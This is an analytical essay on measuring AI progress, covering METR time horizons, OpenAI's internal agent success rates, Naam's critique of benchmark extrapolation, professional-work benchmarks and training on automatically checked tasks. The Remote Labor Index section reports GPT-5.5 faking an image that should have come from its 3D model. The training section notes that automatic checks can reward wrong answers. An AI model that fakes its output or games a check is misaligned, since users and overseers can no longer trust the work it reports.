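For METR's earlier software tasks, about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. With an error of that size, a task METR estimates at 200 hours, or about five working weeks, could take between 50 and 800 hours. Estimates for projects this long may be even less accurate, because experts have fewer finished examples to compare them with.

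Errors in individual tasks partly cancel out, but an error that affects all the long tasks would bias the trend. Suppose METR's task lengths are right at one hour but gradually become too long, until a task it lists as 200 hours really takes 100. Growth from one hour to 100 would then be measured as growth from one hour to 200, which is 7.6 doublings instead of 6.6. Growth would look about 15% faster than it was, which is less than the difference between METR's own estimates of 89 and 131 days per doubling. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test, growth would instead look too slow.

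METR also compared cheaper tasks with costlier ones. The horizon appeared to double at a similar rate on both, but models did somewhat worse on the costlier tasks. If the horizon on costlier tasks were half as long, for example, and grew at the same rate, it would stay one doubling, or three to four months, behind.

The similar growth is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on the software trend. Cheap tasks are the easiest for AI developers to produce in bulk for training. If training on them taught models little that carries over to other work, the horizon should have grown much more slowly on more expensive tasks. But even expensive benchmark tasks usually have a stated goal and a definite end, which a lot of research lacks.

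### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A researcher who chooses a poor question may not find out for months, so METR included tests of judgement. It found that models were weaker than experts when feedback was slow or unclear.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A program can check whether an evaluation runs, but it can't easily check whether the evaluation measures anything important or whether a model could pass it with a trick. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge, although another organisation might have preferred different designs.

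METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true only if the bar was lower than real usefulness, or if METR's staff did not count borderline designs as useful. Either way, models have improved, but their best designs are still marginal.

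In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is very different from training neural networks, but researchers also have to tell strong arguments from weak ones when no quick experiment can settle the matter. Scoring an argument presumably takes far less time than a 200-hour project, so task length probably doesn't explain why models did badly. However, unless an argument contains a definite mistake, the test can only compare a model's score with other people's judgement, so a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would be marked down.

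Neither test gives a time horizon, which would require success rates on judgement tasks of different lengths. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could represent one doubling of the time horizon or five. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

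OpenAI's own researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the company's November report, criticising agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

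### What OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the company's internal use of agents up to October. The Rundown AI reports these success rates for delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

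OpenAI described how it measured success in an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

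If OpenAI used the same method in November, its figures differ from METR's because nobody timed a person on the tasks. The figures also exclude work whose success is hard to establish. METR found models weakest on such work, so OpenAI's figures may overstate the agents' abilities.

The rule about stepping in has the opposite effect. In METR's tests nobody helps the agent, but the instructions are meant to be complete. A researcher at work may step in because the agent has gone wrong, the request was vague, or they have changed their mind. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of these tasks with or without help, compared with 35% on their own.

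Researchers also delegate some kinds of work much more than others. OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. Staff said agents were especially good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that had held office hours to help researchers with experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one ended its office hours so it could work on other improvements.

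So OpenAI's success rates describe the parts of research that people already choose to delegate. They say little about choosing a research direction.

### Turning the success rates into horizons

Two groups of tasks are the minimum needed to draw METR's logistic curve. If we assume that a typical task is in the middle of its group on a logarithmic scale, it is 2.8 hours long in the shorter group and 5.7 in the longer one, so the groups are one doubling apart.

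In October, the log-odds of success were ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 for the shorter tasks and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 per doubling of task length. The 50% horizon is therefore 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is a further 1.39/0.46 = 3.0 doublings shorter, or 16 minutes.

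The same steps for March give a slope of 0.69, a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. At those rates, the 50% horizon doubles every five months and the 80% horizon every 19.

Taken at face value, agents have become much better at long research tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But the data can't support that conclusion, because it depends on the change in slope from 0.69 to 0.46. Suppose instead that the slope was 0.6 in both months, roughly the average on METR's software tasks. The best-fitting curves would then predict success rates of 22% and 14% in March, and 48% and 33% in October. All four are within two percentage points of the reported figures. Even with 1,000 tasks in a group, a success rate of 46% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so OpenAI's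 figures can't easily distinguish between the two versions:

| Slope | Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted separately for each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Fitted separately for each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 50% | 40 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.6 months |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 80% | 8 minutes | 31 minutes | 3.6 months |

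The 50% horizon hardly depends on the choice of slope, because success rates in October were already close to 50%. Its doubling time is between 3.6 and five months, which is similar to METR's software trend or somewhat slower. The 80% horizon is far outside the range of the two groups, so the choice of slope changes its October value twofold and its doubling time fivefold.

The true uncertainty is larger, because success rates may not follow a logistic curve on shorter tasks. If research tasks have the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's software tasks, a model would succeed about as often on 30-minute tasks as on two-minute tasks.

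With the fitted slope, the October curve gives a 73% success rate at 30 minutes. The rate would then stay near 73% for all tasks between two and 30 minutes, and the 80% horizon would be under two minutes. With the slope of 0.6, the success rate at 30 minutes is 80%, so the 80% horizon would be about 30 minutes. Two curves that both match OpenAI's figures to within two points can therefore give 80% horizons that differ more than 15-fold.

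Estimates for longer tasks also require extrapolation. The fitted October curve gives a 17% chance of completing a 24-hour task without help. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The两 claims are compatible because an intern under direction can ask for help and need not succeed every time. A system that can do some tasks of a few days may therefore have a 50% horizon much shorter than that.

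### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He uses OpenAI's November report and similar figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For each company, he compares the 80% horizon on internal work with the horizon that benchmarks would predict.

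The predictions rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Forecasters work out how ECI scores relate to METR's horizons, then use a newer model's ECI score to estimate its horizon when METR has not measured it.

This gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes from the fitted curves above.

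Naam's main comparison is fairer to the benchmarks, because it matches each company's data with the prediction for the models behind them. The ratios are then 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the internal horizons are the same 12 and nine minutes, the benchmarks predict a little over six hours for both companies:

| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On internal work | About 12 minutes | About 9 minutes |
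| Predicted for the matching models | 33 times as long, or 6.6 hours | 41 times as long, or 6.2 hours |
| Predicted for the best model on 1 September | 133 times as long, or 26.7 hours | 177 times as long, or 26.7 hours |

Naam's explanation is that benchmark developers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure. This favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that make up real work, even within computer science. He credits METR with trying to fix this problem through its new tasks.

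OpenAI agrees that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America, the company reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how large the gap is and what it means.

The gap is this large partly because Naam uses the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long, so a predicted 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours. OpenAI's 50% horizon in October was about 2.2 hours, so the gap at 50% is about 12- to 18-fold, which is still large but only around half of what Naam reports at 80%. The 50% figure is also more trustworthy because it needs much less extrapolation from OpenAI's data.

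People who want an agent to work unsupervised may reasonably care more about the 80% horizon, because an agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does. But OpenAI's two groups of tasks cannot establish that horizon to within a factor of ten.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This claim is weaker than his claim about the level, because it depends on how the slope is fitted. The 80% horizon grows very slowly when slopes are fitted separately, but with a constant slope it grows as fast as METR's software horizon and the gap doesn't widen.

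### How much of the gap is real?

Naam lists three explanations for the gap: some tasks may be impossible, the ECI may be the wrong index, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. The Rundown AI adds a fourth, that OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated.

Researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, and delegating more of those tasks can raise the success rate even if the model doesn't improve. For example, an agent might complete 60% of the tasks that suit it and 10% of the others. If the share of suitable tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%, the same increase as in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group.

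As agents improve, people may also trust them with harder work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the increase in length but not for the shift to more high-level work.

Researchers have delegated much more work to agents, whose running time rose elevenfold to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day by October. The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. If some of that increase came from using more tokens on each task, larger token budgets may explain part of the rise in success. Larger budgets lengthened time horizons considerably in cybersecurity.

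These problems affect the growth rate more than the level. They don't explain why agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers choose to give them. People presumably avoid delegating work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned researchers either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task and the models were assigned at random, differences in the tasks or the people can't easily explain this result, so newer models seem to help more with research. The pilot covered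 only one task, and it doesn't give a time horizon for either model because people worked alongside the models throughout.

A researcher may ask for something that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that is in another team's system or a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, but in real work they count as failures, however good the agent is.

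Even a modest number of impossible tasks has a large effect on the 80% horizon. If one task in five were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and any real agent would have an 80% horizon of close to zero. If we assume that a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's groups were impossible and count only the rest, the fitted horizons change as follows:

| Horizon | All tasks, March to October | Possible tasks only, March to October |
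|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 1.2 to 4.1 hours |
| 80% | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 to 44 minutes |

If one in five tasks were impossible, a share used here only for illustration, the 80% horizon in October would be 2.7 times as long, which would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. The horizon's doubling time would fall from 19 months to six, so impossible tasks could also account for much of the apparently slow growth.

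Impossible tasks can't plausibly explain the whole gap, though. If 54% of the tasks in both groups were impossible, agents would have completed every possible two-to-four-hour task but only 76% of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks. The benchmarks predict 80% success at more than six hours. To explain the whole gap, impossible tasks would have to make up an even larger share of the longer tasks.

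Naam's benchmark-based horizons are predictions from ECI scores, not METR measurements. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. METR had warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. The relationship between ECI scores and horizons comes from older, weaker models and may not hold for much stronger ones.

This objection is strongest against the ratios of 133 and 177. The predicted horizons of six to seven hours for the matching models are easier to believe, because they are less than two doublings above METR's results. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out months before October, implies an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours. If the true figure for OpenAI's models were also three to four hours, the 33-fold gap would shrink to 15- to 20-fold.

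The objection is also partly irrelevant, because Naam is criticizing the practice of extending METR's chart with ECI scores and has to use those scores to do so. A large error in them would support his view that people shouldn't rely on such extrapolations, but it would not show that METR's measured horizons are 33 times too long.

Another possible explanation is that the human times may be based on different kinds of people. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, which could easily mean someone who works at OpenAI.

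Whether OpenAI's time estimates are for insiders or newcomers could matter more than anything else. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the same changes. If OpenAI's estimates are for insiders, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would by that ratio be 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, which overlaps with the 26 to 40 hours that the benchmarks predict. On the same assumption, Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% would shrink to between two- and sevenfold.

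The comparison used only a small set of changes to one organisation's code, so the ratios may not apply to OpenAI. Some research tasks also don't depend on knowing a company's systems. But OpenAI's agents do a lot of work on internal infrastructure, where familiarity saves the most time. OpenAI could test this explanation cheaply by timing staff and outside contractors on a sample of the delegated tasks.

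If this explanation is right, the benchmarks accurately reflect what a newcomer could do, but a company would be wrong to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of its own employees' work.

Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, whose models had the longest time horizons on METR's chart for much of 2026. If Anthropic's agents were much better at research than OpenAI's or Google's, his figures would understate the longest internal horizon.

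Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings to remove the 33-fold gap, which is 15 to 22 months at METR's recent rates. Among public models, Claude Fable 5.1 is only slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's software index. A lead would also raise the benchmark prediction for Anthropic's models, so it would not by itself narrow the gap between prediction and practice. It could help explain why Naam's ratios are four times larger when he uses the best model from any company.

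Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. The share isn't comparable with OpenAI's measure, which counts tasks that an agent finishes without intervention. It also can't be converted into a time horizon without success rates for tasks of different lengths.

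METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much better access, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals, a doubt Naam also raises about benchmarks.

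Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published. More data would help but might not settle the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it showed.

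## What do tests of other professional work show?

Tests of law, finance, administration and design work have produced many scores but almost no time horizons, partly because task length seems to matter much less in this work than in software. In the largest study, models were only slightly less likely to succeed when a task was ten times longer, and on a collection of freelance projects length made no difference.

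AI has improved quickly at professional work since late 2025, but its results depend on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat human experts on 85% of tasks in one benchmark and produced acceptable work on only 6% of projects in another.

### Two ways to test professional work

The first of these benchmarks, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compare unlabelled work from an AI model and a human expert, and choose the better one or call a tie.

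The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects, including the client's brief and the finished work, from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They cover fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The benchmark leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client.

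| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, with published results for 220 | 240 projects |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Longest human times | Up to 100 hours in the 220 tasks | Over 100 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score found for 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

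The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, but judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects by then, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out. Progress was uneven on the professional benchmarks that OpenAI did report. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its lead on OpenAI's internal design tasks was much smaller, at 50.0% to 47.4%. OpenAI gives no human completion times for either benchmark.

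Task length alone can't explain the gap between GPT-5.5's scores of 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on freelance projects. The median freelance project takes people 2.3 times as long as the median GDPval task. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, that difference in length would lower a success rate of 85% to about 73%.

The type of output probably matters more. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index is weighted towards multimedia work, at which AI models are generally weaker. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 46% of the failures at launch involved poor quality and 36% involved incomplete work. In a more recent architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have come from its 3D model.

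A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Agents must find the relevant documents among many unrelated files, and the developers designed the tasks to be hard for AI. The two scores also don't measure quite the same thing, because APEX-Agents uses an AI model to grade answers against a list of required facts.

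Even within GDPval, results vary by occupation. At launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat experts at software development but not at every kind of knowledge work, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

### Does success fall with task length?

Mertens and colleagues have the broadest evidence. They turned more than 6,000 descriptions of what US workers do into about 12,000 specific assignments and gave each one to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Models scored 7 or more 60% of the time. The raters also estimated how long each assignment would take a person, usually between one and ten hours.

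The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time. Mertens and colleagues found a fall of 1.08, four times as steep, when they analysed METR's software data. METR's curves use slopes per doubling of human time, which makes these figures 0.08 and 0.33. METR's usual figure is steeper, at 0.6, possibly because METR fits each model separately.

If a model succeeded on 60% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks with the slope for professional work, 34% with Mertens and colleagues' slope for software, and 17% with a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

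The relationship is fairly flat in every kind of work they studied, including these six:

| Type of work | Accepted without edits | Average human time | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Arts, design and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours | −0.18 |
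| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |

The estimate for law is uncertain because it is based on only 600 ratings. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.5, which still excludes a slope as steep as the one in METR's data.

The slope for computing and mathematics is almost the same as the slope for management. If length mattered more in software because of the occupation itself, the computing slope should be close to −1.08. The difference between the studies therefore seems to come from the kind of task and the scoring. METR's agents work through many steps and must pass a fixed test, whereas Mertens and colleagues asked for a single written answer of no more than 700 words and put all the necessary information in the prompt. A short answer to an assignment that would take a person a week may leave out much of what makes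 the work difficult.

Errors in the estimated human times would also make the curve look too flat. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the whole difference from METR's data, and they consider an error that large implausible. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve. If a fifth of the ratings were wrong at random, the true slope would be about −0.49, still less than half as steep as in METR's data.

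The Center for AI Safety found an even flatter relationship between project length and success on the Remote Labor Index. Models were as likely to succeed on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more likely. By comparison, a slope of 0.6 would make the odds of success on a 40-hour project about a seventh of those on a four-hour project.

The time people spend on these projects often reflects the amount of detailed work more than how hard the project is for AI. Models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. But the Center for AI Safety's analysis combines all types of project, so longer projects could still be harder for AI within a single type, such as animation.

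In GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a slope, so it isn't clear whether the fall is as steep as in software. Length may matter more in GDPval than in Mertens and colleagues' study because models have to produce complete files, such as spreadsheets and presentations, instead of short written answers.

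### Why these scores don't give a time horizon

A horizon based only on an overall score depends on the assumed slope, as in METR's comparison of benchmarks. If every project in the Remote Labor Index took 11.5 hours, Fable 5's score of 15.8% would imply a 50% horizon of 1.7 hours with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, but a few hundredths of a second with Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.08. GPT-5.5's score on GDPval would imply a horizon of 37 hours with the first slope and more than a thousand years with the second.

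Results broken down by task length would let researchers measure the slope instead of assuming it. But a time horizon is only meaningful if success falls as tasks get longer, which it didn't for the video questions in METR's comparison. The Center for AI Safety concluded that its own benchmark has no meaningful horizon either, and it continues to report the share of projects completed.

Another problem is that GDPval measures a win rate rather than a success rate. Two equally skilled professionals would each win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, even if all their work was usable. The point at which a model wins half the time would therefore show where it is as good as an expert, rather than where it fails half its tasks. Many of the losing deliverables were also usable. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and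 rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic.

### Is AI improving as fast as in software?

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length at which the best models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and summer 2025. That looks faster than METR's recent estimates of three to four months for software. But when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success lengthens the horizon a lot. Over those 15 months, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. If the curve relating success to task length had a steeper slope of 0.6, the same improvement would give a doubling time of 20 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

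The odds of success on tasks of a fixed length offer a fairer comparison, because they don't require estimating a time horizon. In Mertens and colleagues' study, the odds rose about 1.6-fold in 15 months. METR's recent doubling times, with a slope of 0.6, imply that the odds on a software task would rise 8- to 22-fold over the same period. By this measure, AI improved much more slowly at professional work than at software tasks.

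The other two benchmarks, however, suggest faster progress than in software. Over about eight months, the odds of the best model winning or tying on GDPval rose sixfold, and the odds of completing a project in the Remote Labor Index rose sevenfold. METR's figures for software imply a three- to fivefold rise in eight months.

Some of the gain on the Remote Labor Index came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests gave models one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The studies also cover different periods, and Mertens and colleagues' data stop before the models that made the largest gains on the other two benchmarks. Together, the studies don't establish whether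 AI is improving faster or slower at professional work than at software.

### Why hadn't AI automated ten-minute jobs?

In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still did so many short tasks themselves, such as writing emails, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. It suggested that horizons differ between domains, that real work requires high reliability, and that jobs combine tasks that depend on shared context.

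Epoch AI illustrated how much the domain matters by pointing out that a horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The 2026 results confirm that AI's abilities are very uneven. They also show that some professional work may have no task length below which AI usually succeeds and above which it usually fails, a problem Epoch AI didn't raise.

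Using METR's curve, Epoch AI estimated that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%, because the higher rate requires odds of success about 100 times greater. It acknowledged that people make mistakes too and that the right standard of reliability isn't clear.

If success barely depends on task length, a model with a 50% horizon of many hours may still be unreliable on very short tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models succeeded on about 70% of 1.5-hour tasks by summer 2025. Their slope implies a success rate of only about 75% on ten-minute tasks, so about one in four would still need edits or have to be redone.

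Checking AI's work also takes up much of the time it saves. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables about 90 times as fast as experts, who took an average of 404 minutes, but an expert needed 109 minutes to check each one. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that the whole process, including having the expert redo the task whenever the model's version wasn't good enough, was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If 85% of the deliverables were good enough and checking time stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times as fast, and most of the remaining time would be spent on checking.

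Missing context is a separate obstacle. A model can write a fluent reply to a job offer but may not know whether the person wants the job, when they are free, or what they discussed with the employer last week. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by shortening GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

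None of these benchmarks tests a whole job, with its colleagues, changing priorities and months of accumulated knowledge. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly, professionals would spend more time delegating and checking work but wouldn't be replaced entirely. Early evidence from the freelance market fits this view. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But clients with larger projects may be more likely to ask for AI, so these figures don't show that AI created more work.

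## Do models improve faster where success can be checked automatically?

A program can score an attempt at a coding or mathematics problem at almost no cost, so developers can train models on far more of these problems than on work that needs an expert's opinion. This is a good reason to expect faster progress on such tasks, but there is only weak evidence that it has happened. The evidence is much stronger that automatic tests overstate how good a model's work is. People often confuse this claim about the quality of a model's work with the claim about how fast models improve.

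### How training on verifiable tasks works

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A typical version has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the model so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.
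4. The process repeats over thousands of problems.

The model learns only from groups of attempts in which the scores differ. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including both a success and a failure. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%, so it learns nothing from almost every group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the rarity of success as the main difficulty of this method. When models are trained on human opinions, the problem is instead that the scores are noisy.

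In software, the scoring program is usually a set of unit tests, which check the code's output on chosen inputs. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one, or a proof checker such as Lean checks every step. Factual questions with answers in a database and games with a clear winner can also be scored automatically, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Proof checkers also make it possible to create new training tasks from ordinary software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a set of statements to prove about Rust programs. An agent that solved nearly all of several older benchmarks proved 52.7% of a sample of these statements, so a model could still learn from many of them.

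Automatic checking takes far less time than expert review. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on about 61,000 of its own answers to mathematics problems in roughly three hours, using one machine with eight graphics processors. On GDPval, experts needed 109 minutes to check each piece of AI work. At that speed, one expert working full-time would need about 56 years to check 61,000 answers.

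Some work can't be checked quickly, however much is spent. A researcher who learns after months that a direction was poor can't go back and try 15 others from the same starting point. A lawyer can't argue the same case 16 times to find out which strategy works best. A single verdict is also a poor measure of a strategy, because a case can be lost with a good strategy or won with a bad one.

An automatic check may still reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) rates this risk as low when a program compares final answers in mathematics and medium when it scores answers to search questions. Search scores often measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so an imprecise answer can earn credit. Training then reinforces imprecise answers as well as correct ones.

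### Do automatic tests overstate ability?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored an AI agent's code with automated tests and by manual review. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand and found none good enough to merge into the project's official code.

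Four of those 15 attempts had passed all the tests. One had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the full task. So the agent had done useful work but had not finished the task. Four attempts is a small sample, though. If half of all test-passing code were good enough to merge, four attempts in a row would still fail review about 6% of the time.

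In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

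After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under automatic scoring, with a standard error of 2.7. METR also converted both sets of scores into 50% horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
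| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

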